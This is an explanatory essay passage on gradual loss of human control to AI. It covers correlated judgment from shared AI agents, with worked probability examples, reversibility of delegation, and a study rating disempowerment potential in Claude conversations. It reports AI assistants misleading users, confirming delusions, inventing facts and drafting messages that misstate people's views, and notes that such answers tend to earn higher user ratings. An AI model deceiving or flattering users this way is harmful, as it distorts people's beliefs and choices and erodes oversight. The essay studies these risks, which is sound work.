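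Customers often can't tell how well an AI assistant is serving them. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents bought and sold goods for people. People with the stronger Opus model closed about two more deals on average than those with the weaker Haiku, and the people who did worse did not notice. Similarly, most people who consulted the misleading advisers tested by Sabour and colleagues called them helpful.

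A company's figures may also look good while its staff get worse at judging the AI's work. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of 42 staff at a hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and staff felt more confident. But after a few months, some reported that their intuition was "rusting", and one specialist said, "I approve too quickly." These are impressions from interviews and workshops, so they do not show how much skill anyone lost.

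Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between regulators and other institutions can spread harm as easily as they correct it. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so correction can work, though slowly. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU considered how much the score had determined the bank's decision, rather than relying on the bank's formal authority to make it.

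### Correlated judgment

Rivals and regulators can correct a bad system only if they notice its mistakes, and they are less likely to notice them if they use the same system. When reviewers make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance, their judgments are correlated, and several approvals may amount to little more than one opinion.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same error in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases, so 8 out of 1,000 errors get through. If they always miss the same errors, 200 out of 1,000 get through, although each reviewer is just as good as before.

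Real reviewers will fall somewhere in between. Suppose they judge as one person in a share *c* of cases, perhaps because they all adopt the same assistant's answer, and independently in the rest. The share of errors that all three miss is then

0.2*c* + 0.008(1 − *c*).

| Cases in which the three judge as one | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 10.4% |
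| All | 20% |

Reviewers miss many more errors as a group when they share the same judgment even some of the time. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, three independent reviewers would together miss 0.8%, but three who judge as one in a quarter of cases would miss 5.6%. That is worse than two independent reviewers, who would miss 4%.

A shared AI agent could produce this kind of agreement across a whole profession. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, Herdagdelen and colleagues used coin flips to decide which choices each agent favoured, so the favoured choices differed between participants. Outside the trial, an agent used by many offices might favour the same choices in all of them.

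Suppose 100 offices face the trial's four analytical decisions, using an agent that favors the same four choices in every office. If analysts follow the agent on each decision 86% of the time, as in the trial, and each decision is independent, about 55 offices will make all four of those choices. If analysts chose by coin flip, about 6 offices would make any given set of four choices. A minister who saw 55 matching analyses might well take them for strong confirmation, even though most of the agreement came from using the same agent.

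According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn that such a "false consensus" could make reviews of AI safety less independent. They suggest that agents present the best case for both sides or first ask for the user's view. In a post about a survey of 1,260 social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern that the choices AI tends to make in analysis could shape what people collectively believe about the economy and society.

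Consistency has advantages too. Two asylum claimants with the same story should get the same decision, and officials who judge independently will sometimes treat them differently. A developer can also fix a shared flaw in every office at once, if somebody finds it. People who read the same textbooks already share blind spots, but textbooks change slowly and leave their readers to work through each case, while an assistant can give thousands of offices the same answer on the same day. Buying from a second developer would help only partly, since Shi and colleagues found a large overlap between Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes.

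### Whether people can take decisions back

An organisation that regrets relying on AI can, in principle, stop. In the hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues, staff noticed the problem within months and asked for help. The researchers added a display of what colleagues had decided in earlier cases, when and why, and report that it helped staff rely on the AI more critically. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found polyps at about their old rate once the AI was gone. Neither case fits the idea of a gradual loss of control that nobody notices or can reverse, although the hospital staff had researchers to help them.

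Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why reversal could be harder for a whole society. One is that firms and individuals stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. The benefits office that laid off 15 of its 40 caseworkers could probably hire others. If every benefits office had done the same ten years earlier, there would be few caseworkers to hire and few people to train new ones.

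Another reason is that help from one institution can weaken another. If AI replaced most paid work and the state supported everyone instead, people would have an income, but the state would have more power over them and depend less on their taxes. Similarly, a regulator judging a company's AI-made decisions might need AI to understand them, and would then depend on the quality of a second system.

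These reasons make reversal look slow and expensive. It would be impossible only if those who gain from the new arrangement could also block any return. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, because economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and they believe people can still prevent the outcome.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

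In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in individuals' use of AI assistants. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two are at Anthropic. The four researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

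Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort their beliefs by wrongly telling them that the land is scrub. It might distort their value judgment by pressuring them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment that misstates their position, which they send without reading closely. Deferring to someone does not count in itself, and losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

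A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, the ratings measure the *potential* for disempowerment. The model also separately rated reliance and dependency, which might make disempowerment more likely. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

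| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms delusions or invents facts |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
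| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 | The user cannot function without the AI |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would mean about 76,000 cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. The users usually took an active part, asking what to do or whether they were in the right and then accepting the answer.

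Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. People had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above it when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Training an assistant on such ratings alone could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this risk with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict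 which answers people prefer. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

Transcripts leave out most of the evidence needed to tell whether small acts of reliance add up to a loss of control. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone became more dependent over months, asked a friend for a second opinion, or regretted a decision without telling Claude. The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

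The ratings are also rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

Above all, these are mostly consumers' conversations with one company's assistant, so they show little about whether ministries or banks are losing control of their decisions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could link individual use to institutions, since people who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If the AI distorts its users' judgments, work that reflects those distortions could spread because it is cheaper or faster.

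### What would count for or against the claim

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and the role of AI in courts and policymaking. Those figures would measure how much people delegate, but people could delegate a lot and still get exactly what they want. Other observations would test the premises more directly.

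| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions need human judgment to serve people | Agencies that automate more respond less to complaints and elections | They respond just as well, or better |
| AI takes over judgment | Randomly changing an assistant's leans changes more decisions each year | Its influence levels off or falls as users gain experience |
| Competition punishes caution | Firms with strict oversight lose customers even when their work is better | Buyers, insurers or courts reward careful firms |
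| Lost influence is hard to regain | Offices that try to work without AI cannot do so after months of retraining | They recover within weeks |

To test for correlated judgment, researchers could compare offices that use the same model with offices that use different ones, and see which group's decisions become more alike. They would also need to check whether the offices that agreed were right.

The claim is harder to refute because rising prosperity would not count against it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which the economy booms and public services improve while people's share of influence shrinks.
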